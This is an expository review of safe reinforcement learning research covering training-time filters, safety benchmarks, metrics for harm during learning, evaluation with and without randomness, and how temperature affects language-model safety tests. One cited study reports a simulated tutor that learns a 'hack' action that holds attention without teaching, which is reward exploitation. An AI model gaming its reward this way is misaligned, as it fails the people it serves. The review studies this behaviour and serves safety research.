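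An ε-greedy agent can also lose its safeguard just because ε decays. In *Don't do it*, Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022) tested a version of ε-greedy that checks only its random actions against safety rules. Once ε has fallen to 0.01, the rules cover only about one action in a hundred. They warn that such an agent may act unsafely in an unfamiliar state once exploration ends, so they also tested a version that checks every action. Both versions reduced deaths in training across five games, but neither eliminated them, mainly because the rules checked only one step ahead.

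### Filters used only in testing

A developer may instead leave the agent unprotected while it learns and add a filter afterwards. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) tests this in a simulated tutoring system. In its smallest task, the tutor makes one choice per episode. The action "hack" holds the student's attention without teaching anything. It earns 1 point and violates a safety constraint. The action "prog" teaches a lesson, earns 0.6 points and violates no constraint.

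Olukola and Rahimi trained each method for 20,000 episodes in ten runs. In the last 1,000 episodes, the unconstrained agent chose "hack" 99.9 per cent of the time and violated the constraint in nearly every episode. The agent whose filter was applied only at test time behaved identically during training. In evaluation, the filter stopped every violation, but the return fell from 0.999 to 0.0005. An agent that learned under the constraint from the start earned 0.600 and violated it in 0.07 per cent of episodes.

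Olukola and Rahimi also prove that in some tasks, filtering a finished policy always earns less than learning under the constraint. Their argument works only if the filter cannot switch to an action the policy never uses, although the condition they state is looser. A filter free to choose any permitted action could pick "prog" here and earn 0.6. The collapse in return therefore comes partly from a poor substitute action, and a better filter would avoid it. But no filter applied only at test time could have prevented the violations during training.

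In a longer task with five lessons in sequence, the filtered policy earned 2.94 and the constrained learner 3.54. The filter eliminated "hack", but about three-quarters of steps still held the student's attention without teaching anything, probably because the policy kept repeating lessons the student had mastered. The constrained learner still chose "hack" about 30 per cent of the time.

A filter added after training is more useful when conditions change. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) describes a policy trained to balance a pole on a moving cart. In the original task, the policy was always safe on its own, and adding a shield only reduced its reward. When the task lasted longer, the policy alone almost never stayed safe, while the shielded policy always did. Testing the frozen policy only in the original task would have suggested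 that the shield was unnecessary.

### The same filter in both phases

Keeping the safeguard on during and after training avoids the mismatch. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) takes this approach, on the grounds that an agent's dependence on its filter does no harm if the filter is never removed. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a suitable filter need not reduce the agent's eventual performance. The guarantee applies to the policy and filter together.

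An abrupt filter can make learning unstable. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a filter substitutes a fixed safe action, the outcome no longer depends on what the policy proposed. The agent therefore gets little information about which proposals were better.

A cart-and-pole experiment demonstrated the problem. A backup controller steered the cart towards the centre of the track, while the agent's task was to hold it at the centre, 10 centimetres away or 20 centimetres away. With abrupt overrides, the backup controller intervened less often at first. When the target was off-centre, this improvement stopped after about 20,000 steps, and the errors in the agent's value estimates rose sharply.

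Their alternative, AutoSafe, blends the two actions:

action taken = (1 − λ) × proposed action + λ × safe action

The weight λ rises smoothly from 0 in clearly safe states to 1 at the safety boundary, so the agent's proposal still affects the outcome until it reaches the boundary. Blending also reduces exploration near danger, because it multiplies the variance of the agent's random choices by (1 − λ)². On a simulated four-rotor drone, AutoSafe averaged a return of 741 with no violations over five runs, while abrupt overrides averaged a return of 17.5 with 50 violations. In a blood glucose control task, however, neither method had any violations and abrupt overrides had a slightly higher return. These scores are for the blended controller, so a developer who removed the safe component would have to test the remaining policy again.

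### Giving the agent only safe actions

Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, avoided overrides by restricting what the agent could propose. Their agent picks from a fixed list of settings for a quadcopter's stabilising controller rather than controlling the motors directly. Each setting is meant to keep the quadcopter within safe limits, so even a random choice should be safe.

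They trained a DQN agent and then tested it in simulation with four ways of choosing actions, using 40 flights for each.

| How the agent chose | Average return | Average changes of setting | Largest pitch angle | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −1,873 | 27 | 18.0° | 0 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | −1,914 | 206 | 18.0° | 0 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.3 | −2,143 | 515 | 18.3° | 0 |
| Random | −2,353 | 987 | 18.8° | 0 |

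Switching off exploration at ε = 0.3 improved the return by about 271 points and did not change the number of violations. The flights took place after training, so they do not show what happened during learning. The random flights are still a reasonable substitute for early exploration, because an ε-greedy agent with ε = 1 also acts at random. Forty flights without a violation are consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 7 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence.

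The mathematical argument also has a gap, because Tsai and colleagues show only that each setting is stable when used alone, with its own safe region. Switching between individually stable controllers can make a system unstable unless they share a safe region or the switches are far enough apart. The random policy changed settings an average of 987 times per 1,000-step flight without a violation, which is encouraging evidence for this quadcopter but not a proof.

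Restricting the actions also requires knowing in advance which ones are safe. Tsai and colleagues simulated a vehicle weighing 1.5 kilograms, and a real vehicle with a heavier load or a damaged rotor might leave the safe range under any setting on the list.

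## Simulated robot benchmarks

Tsai and colleagues could list safe settings for their quadcopter in advance, but most learning robots have to find out which movements are dangerous. Researchers compare methods for such robots on benchmarks, which are shared sets of simulated tasks with common measures of reward and safety cost. The agents in these benchmarks are neural networks that control continuous movements.

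### Safety Gym and the cost rate

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot arenas. The robot is a point, a wheeled car or a four-legged walker called Doggo. It must reach a series of goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding forbidden areas, vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route. Eighteen of the arenas have a safety cost, which is 1 for each step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the experiments set a cost limit of 25 per episode.

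Ray and colleagues proposed evaluating each method on three measures: return per episode and safety cost per episode, both at the end of training, and the cost rate over all of training. Some earlier studies had compared learning curves by eye, and others had counted visits to unsafe states. Ray and colleagues argued that a measure of harm in training should cover everything the agent did, not only its behavior in separate test episodes.

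They expected the choice of cost rate to be controversial, so they gave several reasons for it. A lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. Rates, unlike total costs, can be compared across runs of somewhat different lengths. The rate also counts harm that stays within the budget, which matters because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. Multiplying the rate by the episode length gives the average cost of a training episode, so a rate of 0.025 or less means that this average was within the budget of 25.

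That standard is lenient. The point and car robots trained for ten million steps, or 10,000 episodes, so an agent that exactly met the budget throughout training would take 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained for ten times as long, so it could take 2.5 million.

Ray and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses of the cost rate. Averaging over a very long run can hide a bad beginning. An agent that swings between very safe and very unsafe behaviour, like the learner that alternated between actions A and B in the earlier example, can also have the same cost rate as a steady one.

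Under their ranking rule, any agent that exceeds the cost budget ranks below every agent that stays within it. Between two agents within the budget, one is better if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure.

### Five algorithms compared

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms, with three runs per arena. PPO and TRPO both limit how much each update can change the policy, and both ignore safety cost. PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag add a Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable weight on cost described earlier. CPO (constrained policy optimization) calculates a new weight at every update and is meant to keep the agent within budget throughout training. The table shows results averaged over all 18 arenas, scaled so that PPO's figures equal 1. The middle column counts only cost above the budget, so the target is 0.

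| Algorithm | Return at the end | Excess cost at the end | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

The two Lagrangian methods removed about 98 per cent of PPO's excess cost but lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of its return. CPO kept most of the return but exceeded the cost limit in nearly every arena. Ray and colleagues attribute these violations to approximation errors in CPO's updates. They note that the result contradicts the original CPO experiments, which they think used easier tasks.

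The two safety columns rank the algorithms almost identically, with only the Lagrangian methods changing places. One likely reason is that the cost rate covers a long run, much of it after the agent's behaviour has settled. It therefore measures mostly late behaviour and reflects little of the first few hundred episodes, when a real robot would be most likely to break something.

The end-of-training figures seem to come from the last training episodes, when the policies were still sampling their actions at random. If so, Safety Gym's protocol can detect the progress term in the earlier identity but not the exploration term.

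The averages also hide agents that did almost nothing. In the Doggo arenas, PPO-Lag's excess cost of 0.021 and cost rate of 0.218 were about as good as its results elsewhere, but its return was 0.0, while ordinary PPO learned to walk there. A robot that never learned to walk is hard to distinguish from one that walks carefully by safety cost alone.

Ray and colleagues point out another limit of algorithms like these, which discard old experience after each update. An agent trained this way must keep having unsafe experiences to keep learning from them. The Pong agent of Saunders and colleagues had a related problem. It began to forget catastrophes once it rarely encountered them.

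### What later benchmarks kept

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the Safety Gym tasks on newer software, added others such as running below a speed limit, and tested 16 algorithms. Their main tables report the return and cost of trained policies, but not the cost rate. They show harm during training only in a bar chart, which sorts episodes into bands from strongly safe to strongly unsafe.

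Even this chart shows differences that a final score can miss. PPO-Lag spent more of its training at both extremes than CPO did. A variant that adjusts the weight on cost with a PID controller earned similar rewards with fewer strongly unsafe episodes. A PID controller is a standard feedback rule that also responds to how fast an error is changing. When an agent's cost swings widely, its final score depends partly on when training stops.

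Final scores also depend on the implementation of the algorithm. Ji and colleagues compared their version of TRPO-Lag with two older ones on a task where a simulated humanoid must not run too fast. The final cost was 2.38 times the budget in their version, and 0.79 and 0.01 times in the others. The agent with the lowest cost earned only 5 per cent of PPO's return, so it had probably barely learned to run.

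*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports that GUARD, a benchmark of TRPO-based methods on a wide range of tasks and robots, kept the cost rate as a measure. OmniSafe, another widely cited project, is a library of algorithms, so researchers who use it choose which measures to report.

### The longest unsafe run

Eckel and colleagues criticize the cost rate for not distinguishing one long violation from many short ones. In their example, two paths past a forbidden zone have similar total costs, but the longest unbroken stay in the zone is 8 steps on one path and 3 on the other. They consider the long stay more harmful and also less useful for learning, because the agent learns from brief crossings where the boundary lies.

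Their measure is called EMCC, for expected maximum consecutive cost steps. For each episode τ, let d_τ be the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps and l_τ the length of the episode. A batch D contains the episodes collected between two updates of the policy. Then

MCC(D) = the largest value of d_τ / l_τ in batch D

EMCC = the average of MCC(D) over the batches in training

Suppose two episodes of 50 steps each contain 8 unsafe steps. The unsafe steps occur in a single run in the first episode and in runs of 3, 3 and 2 in the second. Both episodes have a total cost of 8 and a cost rate of 0.16, but their scores, calculated as the longest unsafe run divided by episode length, are 8/50 = 0.16 and 3/50 = 0.06.

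Eckel and colleagues calculate the score separately for each third of training and average only the worst tenth of the batches. They test it on their own task, in which an agent tries to get close to a point inside a forbidden circle. The budget is 5 unsafe steps per 50-step episode. The table gives averages over three runs in the version with the most cutouts in the circle. WCSAC is a variant of SAC that limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes.

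| Algorithm | Final cost | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 8.28 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| WCSAC | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| TRPO-Lag | 9.00 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

CPO and WCSAC tie on cost rate. WCSAC's final policy is much safer, but CPO's violations during training were shorter. In the last third of training, unsafe runs in WCSAC's worst episodes averaged 25 steps, or half the episode. If those episodes were a tenth of its total, they alone added 2.5 to its average cost per episode, compared with 0.01 in the tests after training. Either WCSAC's exploration or the instability of its policy between updates must have caused harm that did not show up in the final test.

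TRPO-Lag has the lowest late EMCC in the table but the most dangerous final policy. It learned to take a short route straight through the forbidden zone, so its runs of consecutive unsafe steps were short. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. An agent that alternated safe and unsafe steps for an entire episode would also have a low EMCC, only 0.02, even though it would be in the forbidden zone half the time.

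Dividing training into thirds also shows when the worst violations occur. They mostly came early for on-policy algorithms and showed no clear trend for off-policy ones. On a task in which a one-legged robot must hop below a speed limit, CPO's violation score fell from 0.79 in the first third to 0.31 in the second and 0.18 in the last. The score of SAC-Lag, an off-policy method, rose from 0.61 to 0.94 and then 0.97. The comparison slightly disadvantages the on-policy methods because their batches held ten or more episodes instead of one, and the worst of ten episodes is usually worse than a single one. They still had lower scores late in this task, so batch size does not explain the difference.

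### Fast learning and harm in training

Most of these comparisons use three runs per task. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) measured how unreliable that is. The benchmark simulates thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor, which let the researchers train each method 20 times on eight tasks. With three runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval of a final score extended about 40 per cent either side of the mean, compared with 22 per cent with five runs. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar scores, so the interval was narrower than it was after 20 runs.

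Their main experiments use ten runs of 500 million steps. The final policy's scores reveal neither how quickly a method learned nor how often it broke the budget on the way, so Tomilin and colleagues added two measures, with C for the cost per episode at a given point in training and d for the budget of 25:

reward efficiency = average return over training / best final return of any compared method

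cumulative violation = average over training of max(0, C − d) / d

The second measure, cumulative violation, is the excess without cancellation from the theorems, averaged over training and divided by the budget. Unlike the cost rate, it excludes harm within the budget, so it can be 0 even if every episode incurs 25 units of cost.

Tomilin and colleagues applied these measures to four methods on the easiest level of each task. PPOLag is the Lagrangian method, and PPOPID is its variant with a feedback controller. P3O gradually raises a penalty while the agent is over budget, and FOCOPS limits both the expected cost and the size of each policy update.

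P3O had the highest average reward efficiency, at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPOLag and 0.48 for PPOPID, and it learned faster than both on five of the eight tasks. It also had the highest cumulative violation on five of the six tasks where at least one method exceeded the budget. This may be partly because its penalty weight starts at 0.01 and rises by 10% at a time, so it takes about 48 increases to reach 1, however large the violations are. PPOLag raises its weight in proportion to the amount over budget.

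The contrast between the two phases is sharpest on a task that rewards a humanoid for moving forward below a speed limit.

| Method | Final return | Final cost (budget 25) | Over budget during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 2,443 | 12.0 | Yes |
| PPOPID | 2,416 | 14.3 | Yes |
| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | Yes, by more than 25 per episode on average |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | No |

All four final policies count as safe, so a table of final costs would not show that three of the methods exceeded the limit during training. P3O's average excess amounts to more than six million units of cost over the run, yet its final policy earned lower returns than those of both Lagrangian methods. FOCOPS stayed within the limit both during and after training, but mainly because it barely learned to move.

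PPOLag and PPOPID have nearly the same final scores in this table. During training, however, PPOPID had the lower cumulative violation on every task where either method exceeded the budget. This gives developers a reason to prefer PPOPID for a robot that learns while it works.

These rankings depend on settings. On a task where the robot pushes a block, changing one setting of the underlying PPO algorithm raised the returns of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81, well above FOCOPS, which had been ahead. It is also unclear whether the violation figures cover the agent's training, because Tomilin and colleagues say in one place that the costs come from evaluated episodes and in another that they come from training. Only costs from training would meet the standard that Ray and colleagues set.

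### Safe plans found through unsafe ones

If learning quickly tends to involve violations, preventing them may stop an agent from finding a good policy at all. The clearest evidence comes from a simulated planning task rather than a robot. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan air strikes in a wargame simulator. The agent makes one decision per episode, picking one of 8,640 plans, which the simulator then plays out. A mission violates the limits if crewed aircraft are lost, return with too little fuel or enter closed airspace. The agent can always stand down, which violates nothing and earns a reward of about 0.34, roughly half that of a successful mission.

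Bagci and colleagues trained each learner three times, using 8,000 missions spread over five scenarios each time. The constrained learners were supposed to keep violations to 5 per cent of missions. The researchers tested each policy by flying its most probable plan 200 times per scenario. The table combines the three runs, and its last column covers the two hardest scenarios, which give six cases per learner.

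| Learner | Training missions with a violation | Test missions with a violation | Mean test reward | Hard cases in which it attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 42.2% | 44.2% | 0.686 | 6 of 6 |
| PPO-Lag | 14.3% | 0.4% | 0.581 | 2 of 6 |
| PPO-Lag without the closed routes | 11.6% | 6.8% | 0.570 | 3 of 6 |
| CPO | 9.3% | 1.7% | 0.497 | 0 of 6 |
| FOCOPS | 7.1% | 0.4% | 0.500 | 0 of 6 |
| HardNet-PPO | 4.1% | 0.5% | 0.574 | 2 of 6 |

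Both hard scenarios had plans that achieved the mission without any violations in 200 tests. PPO, which had no safety constraint, found such a plan in three of its six cases. In those three cases, its violation rate in the scenario rose to between 65 and 70.5 per cent before falling to between 12 and 17.5 per cent by the end of training. In the other three cases, the rate never fell, and the final plan broke a limit in nearly every test.

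The constrained learners rarely went through such a phase. In 23 of their 30 hard cases, they ended up not attacking. In the other seven, they found a safe and effective plan in three, attacked and broke the limits in two, and attacked without destroying anything in two. They attacked in 42 of 45 cases in the three easier scenarios, so they had not stopped attacking in general.

The records of HardNet-PPO, the method Bagci and colleagues propose, show how this retreat happens. The agent may choose only plans that a learned risk model classifies as safe, except in a limited number of exploratory missions. One violation suspends this exploration in its scenario for about 20 missions. To be 95 per cent confident that a plan fails no more than 5 per cent of the time, a learner needs 59 trials without a failure, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. In one run on a hard scenario, HardNet-PPO attacked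 only 58 times in the 1,200 missions for which exploration was restricted, and 55 of those attacks broke a limit. A second run had 64 attacks and 54 violations. Neither run produced the evidence the agent needed, and in both it settled on standing down. In the third run, early exploration happened to reach the safe plan, and the agent went on to attack 301 times with 46 violations.

Bagci and colleagues suspect that the other constrained learners retreated for the same reason, but they have not shown it. The bandit theorem concerns a similar failure, in which learners stop trying an option after a few bad results.

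PPO-Lag's results also allow a rough estimate of both terms in the identity for safety cost. PPO-Lag violated the limits in 14.3 per cent of training missions, in 5.8 per cent of tests that drew plans at random from its final policy, and in 0.4 per cent of tests that used the most probable plan. About 8.5 points of the improvement therefore came from progress in learning and 5.4 from removing the randomness. PPO, by contrast, was about as dangerous after training as during it. Most of its test violations were entries into closed airspace, which its reward did not penalize.

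### Does harm in a simulator matter?

These missions were simulated, as was P3O's humanoid, so no aircraft was at risk and nobody was hurt when the humanoid ran too fast. A developer who trains entirely in simulation can therefore argue that only the final policy should count. Ray and colleagues themselves say that dangerous exploration in a simulator is "usually not concerning", and Vandergrift and colleagues accept testing only the final policy in such cases.

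The planning study strengthens this argument, because it suggests that avoiding simulated harm can hinder learning. HardNet-PPO's limit on simulated harm protected no one, and it apparently caused the agent to miss a safe plan in two of three runs on one scenario. A developer in that position might do better to let the agent fail freely in the simulator and then test the trained agent rigorously.

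Freedom to fail during training is not enough by itself, since PPO still had a 44 per cent violation rate in testing. Unsafe habits can also persist after the developer adds a constraint. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents with PPO alone for half the available steps, then with a constrained method. On a path with hazards, two-legged walkers trained this way did better than those constrained from the start, which had become too cautious. With a robot arm reaching past hazards, every method except FOCOPS ended over budget.

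Ray and colleagues justify measuring harm during training by predicting that developers will have to train agents directly in the real world for very complex systems and for tasks that involve people, where they expect simulators to prove inadequate. Simulated collisions in Safety Gym would then matter because they indicate which methods would cause fewer real ones. Ji and colleagues repeated the prediction in nearly the same words four years later.

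Neither paper offers much evidence for the prediction, and the development of CRAX is evidence against it. Simulators are now so fast that experiments that would once have taken a year can finish in two weeks, and Tomilin and colleagues cite work in which policies trained in simulation transferred to physical robots. The prediction is less plausible for walking or avoiding pillars than for tasks that depend on how people react, which none of these benchmarks includes.

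Even if training does move into the real world, these benchmarks don't represent it well in one respect. At CRAX's control rate, 500 million steps would take a single real humanoid about 87 days of continuous movement, and no laboratory would let it break a speed limit millions of times in that time. Developers would want to know how much damage a method does in its first hours, but a measure averaged over the entire run gives those hours almost no weight.

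A second reason to keep the training record applies even to people who work only in simulation. If the cost per episode was still swinging above and below the budget when training ended, the final policy may be safe only by luck, and stopping slightly later might have produced an unsafe one. A steady cost curve makes the final score more credible.

### What a simulated cost leaves out

Safety Gym assigns the same cost to touching a vase, entering a forbidden area and hitting a moving object, so 25 light touches use up the budget just as 25 violent collisions would. The forbidden areas are circles on the floor with no physical effect. A simulated robot can drive through one, incur the cost and continue undamaged, whereas a real robot that fell down a staircase would not finish the episode or start the next one.

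The amount of simulated harm also varies with the simulator. Tomilin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot under the same speed limit in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium, using OmniSafe's PPO-Lag in Safety-Gymnasium. Both robots ended with a return near 3,000 and a cost close to the budget of 25. But the CRAX robot reached that return in about 1.0 million steps, compared with 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and exceeded the budget by less along the way. The cause is unclear because the two simulators handle contact with the ground differently and the experiment used different versions of PPO-Lag. The results suggest that final scores may carry over between simulators better than the amount of harm during training does.

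Results also depend on the robot's sensors. In most of these tasks, the robot receives lists of distances and joint positions. When Tomilin and colleagues gave agents small camera images instead, every method earned less and had more trouble staying within the budget. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images. A real robot that relies on cameras could therefore do more harm while learning, and be less safe afterwards, than benchmark results for the same algorithm suggest.

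## Freezing a neural network and switching off its randomness

Before testing a trained simulated robot, a developer usually turns off learning and replaces the policy's random draws with a fixed choice. The effect of each change is easy to work out by hand on the cliff grid, but much harder to predict in a neural network, where one update can alter behaviour in many situations at once.

Saunders and colleagues measured the effect of each change separately in their Pong agent. The table shows how many catastrophes the agent attempted per episode, all of which the Blocker network prevented.

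| | Still learning | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Agent draws its actions at random from its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always takes its most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Freezing the network cut attempts by three-quarters when the random draws were left on. Turning the draws off eliminated the remaining attempts in the frozen network, but made attempts more than six times as frequent in the network that was still learning.

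The likely reason is that learning kept shifting the network's probabilities. Long after the agent had mastered the game, the probability of a catastrophic action still ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 0.3. When a dangerous action becomes the most probable one, an agent that always picks the most probable action takes it every time until an update corrects the network, while an agent that samples takes it only some of the time. If the network were frozen while a dangerous action was the most probable, no update would correct it.

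### Removing the noise from a robot's actions

A robot's action is often a list of numbers, such as the torque for each motor. During training, the policy computes these numbers and the agent adds random noise to explore. During testing, many researchers leave out the noise and use the computed values, known as the mean action. Researchers often evaluate SAC this way, as Vandergrift and colleagues did with their running robot. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, describe the practice as common in software libraries and benchmarks. They also write that controllers with random actions typically fail the standards of reliability, safety and traceability that industrial plants and self-driving cars require.

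They prove a limit on how much the return can change when the noise goes. Write J_A for the expected return with noise and J_D for the expected return without it. If the return changes smoothly with the actions, then

|J_D − J_A| ≤ L × √d × σ

Here σ measures the size of the noise, d is the number of values in each action, and L limits how much the return can change when the actions change slightly. Halving the noise therefore halves the largest possible gap. Training with noise also affects which policy the agent learns. The policy that is best with noise falls short of the best noise-free policy by at most 2L√d σ, and in some tasks by at least 0.28L√d σ.

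The bound is of little use near a hazard. For a robot beside a staircase, a few centimetres can separate a normal episode from a fall, so L is very large. L also grows with the length of the task, roughly as 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for a discount factor of 0.99. The bound covers changes in both directions, so a developer cannot use it to predict whether switching off the noise will help or harm.

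Montenegro and colleagues tested the theory with simple linear controllers for three simulated robots, Swimmer, Hopper and HalfCheetah. Each run lasted 200,000 episodes, with a noise variance between 0.01 and 100. As predicted, the gap between the two returns widened as the noise grew. When the agent added noise to its actions, the best noise-free controllers came from a variance of 1 for Swimmer and 10 for the other two robots, not from the least noise. Too little noise can slow learning or trap it in a poor solution. A developer who tuned the noise by online return might therefore choose a lower setting and get a worse noise-free controller.

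Relying on theory alone to close the gap would take a lot of training. With fixed noise, halving the error takes about eight times as many episodes, and a shortfall proportional to the noise remains. To remove this shortfall, the developer has to reduce the noise along with the error, and halving the error then takes 32 to 128 times as many episodes.

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the result to safety costs. Switching off the noise can raise or lower each expected cost by up to a similar bound, so a policy that exactly meets its budget in training may exceed it afterwards. A developer who knew L could compensate by lowering the training budget by L√d σ, but developers rarely know L. The guarantee also assumes that the problem has a suitable solution without randomness. The earlier choice between actions A and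 B has no such solution, because the best policy within that budget takes A at random in 30% of episodes.

The mean can be an action the agent never took during training. If a drone has learned to pass a tree on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the average of the two steering commands flies it into the tree. A policy that adds Gaussian noise to a single action cannot learn this pattern, but more flexible policies can, and for them the most probable action is safer than the mean.

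### When random actions help

Suppose a robot has to reach a charger in the middle of a corridor three cells long. It starts in one of the two end cells, chosen at random, and its sensor readings are the same in both. The robot loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Without randomness, the robot has to move in the same direction from both ends, so it reaches the charger from one and pushes against a wall at the other.

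| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Always right | −50.5 |
| Right, with exploration at ε = 0.1 | About −10.5 |
| Left or right with equal probability | −2 |

Switching off exploration lowers the return by about 40 points, and the best policy is the most random of the three. Montenegro and colleagues note that the best policy is often random when an agent cannot observe everything relevant to its choice. In friend and foe, random moves helped instead by making the agent hard to predict.

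Random actions do more harm when a single mistake is fatal. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that random actions can free a stuck agent, but that frequent ones prevent long episodes in games where some actions are deadly. If one of four actions is deadly at every step, an agent with ε = 0.01 that otherwise plays perfectly survives for 400 steps on average, whereas it would survive indefinitely with exploration off.

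### A robot study that changed two things at once

*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trained simulated robots to push a box past obstacles to a goal in Safety Gym tasks. A SAC agent picks a nearby target position, a planner computes a path to it that avoids the obstacles, and a third component follows the path. The planner weights its constraints, including obstacle avoidance, much as a Lagrangian method weights cost.

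During training, Yang and colleagues kept these weights fixed to save computation and encourage exploration, and the robots committed some safety violations. For the tests, they let the planner adjust the weights for each path and had the agent use its mean action. Across six tasks, with 50 test episodes per policy, the robots averaged 0 to 0.48 unsafe steps per episode and succeeded in 55 to 88 per cent of episodes.

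Yang and colleagues credit the adjusted weights for the reduction in violations. This is plausible, because the planner is designed to avoid obstacles. But the switch from sampled to mean actions happened at the same time, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects. Testing one final policy in all four combinations of fixed or adjusted weights and sampled or mean actions would separate them.

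The rule for ending a test episode also affected the scores. On one task, agents trained with CPO averaged a cost of 5.04 when the episode ended as soon as the box reached the goal, and 16.45 when they received a new goal each time the box reached the old one and continued for 1,000 steps.

Yang and colleagues also tried their method on a real robot arm, which pushed the box to the goal in 8 of 10 trials and had no violations. An arm controlled by TRPO-Lag also had no violations, but never got the box to the goal. Ten trials without a violation are consistent with a true violation rate of up to 26 per cent per trial, at 95 per cent confidence.

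### One answer or many from a language model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one. Reinforcement learning depends on these draws because it compares different answers to the same request and reinforces the better ones. In many tests, the software skips the draw and always takes the most probable token, which makes the results easier to reproduce.

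A setting called temperature, T, controls the randomness. If token i has probability p_i at T = 1, its probability at another temperature is

p_i^(1/T) / (sum of p_j^(1/T) over all tokens j)

As T approaches zero, the probability of the most probable token approaches one. Suppose a model can either refuse a dangerous request or give an unsafe answer, and its first token determines which it does. The table shows the chance of an unsafe answer for two such requests.

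| Temperature | Request 1 | Request 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 69% |
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 57% |

Removing the randomness makes the model look perfectly safe on the first request and completely unsafe on the second. A test at temperature 0 gives the same result for a request that the model would answer unsafely 40 per cent of the time as for one it would always refuse.

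Always taking the top token doesn't necessarily produce the most probable answer. Suppose a model starts an answer with "The" 60 per cent of the time and with "I" 40 per cent of the time. After "The", it has ten equally likely continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 6 per cent. After "I", it gives the same refusal nine times out of ten, so that refusal has a probability of 36 per cent. A test that always takes the top token would start with "The" and miss the refusal, which is the model's most common answer.

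In use, a model may receive the same request thousands of times. If each answer is unsafe with probability p, then all n answers are safe with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one unsafe answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of failure per answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
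| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The formula assumes that the answers are independent and have the same p. Fresh draws from a frozen model for the same request satisfy both conditions. Repeating a test with the same random seed does not, because the seed fixes the random numbers and the model should therefore give the same answer each time.

Requests differ in p, and an average can hide this. Suppose a test set has 900 requests with p = 0.02 and 100 with p = 0.6. At temperature 0, the model gives unsafe answers to 10 per cent of the requests. Drawing one answer per request at temperature 1 gives an average of 7.8 per cent, so a developer might conclude that randomness makes the model slightly safer. But with 100 answers per request, about 88 per cent of the requests produce at least one unsafe answer. Using the average p of 0.078 in the formula would give nearly 100 per cent, which is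 too high because most requests have a much lower p.

The average rate of unsafe answers measures the total damage when each one does a little, but the chance of at least one matters more when a single unsafe answer is enough to cause a disaster. A test at temperature 0 is appropriate if the developer will also run the model at temperature 0, but it covers only the exact wording tested, because rewording a request can change how likely each answer is.

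The formula also applies to PPO-Lag's final policies in the wargame study by Bagci and colleagues. These policies had a violation rate of 5.8 per cent with random draws and 0.4 per cent without them. If each mission used a randomly chosen scenario and training run, the chance of at least one violation in 20 missions would be about 70 per cent with random draws and about 8 per cent without them.

### Policy churn

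Without random draws, a developer still has to decide which version of the network to freeze, and the choice matters because consecutive versions can behave differently. Schaul and colleagues tested two agents on 15 Atari games and measured how often a single update changed an agent's top-rated action in states taken from its experience. The top action changed in about 9 per cent of states for DoubleDQN, a variant of DQN, and in about 6 per cent for R2D2, a larger agent with a different type of network.

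Schaul and colleagues call this rapid change policy churn, and it surprised specialists. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the top action in 10 per cent of states, the median answer was 1,000.

Much of the churn does not improve the policy. Late in training on Pong, when the agent's score had stopped rising, the top action still changed in about 5 per cent of states with each update. Some changes are probably harmless. A tiny adjustment can reverse the order of two actions with estimates of 5.00 and 4.99, and the agent loses little if they really are almost equally good. Churn fell when Schaul and colleagues used an algorithm that widens the differences between estimates, and it fell sharply when they restricted learning to a linear function.

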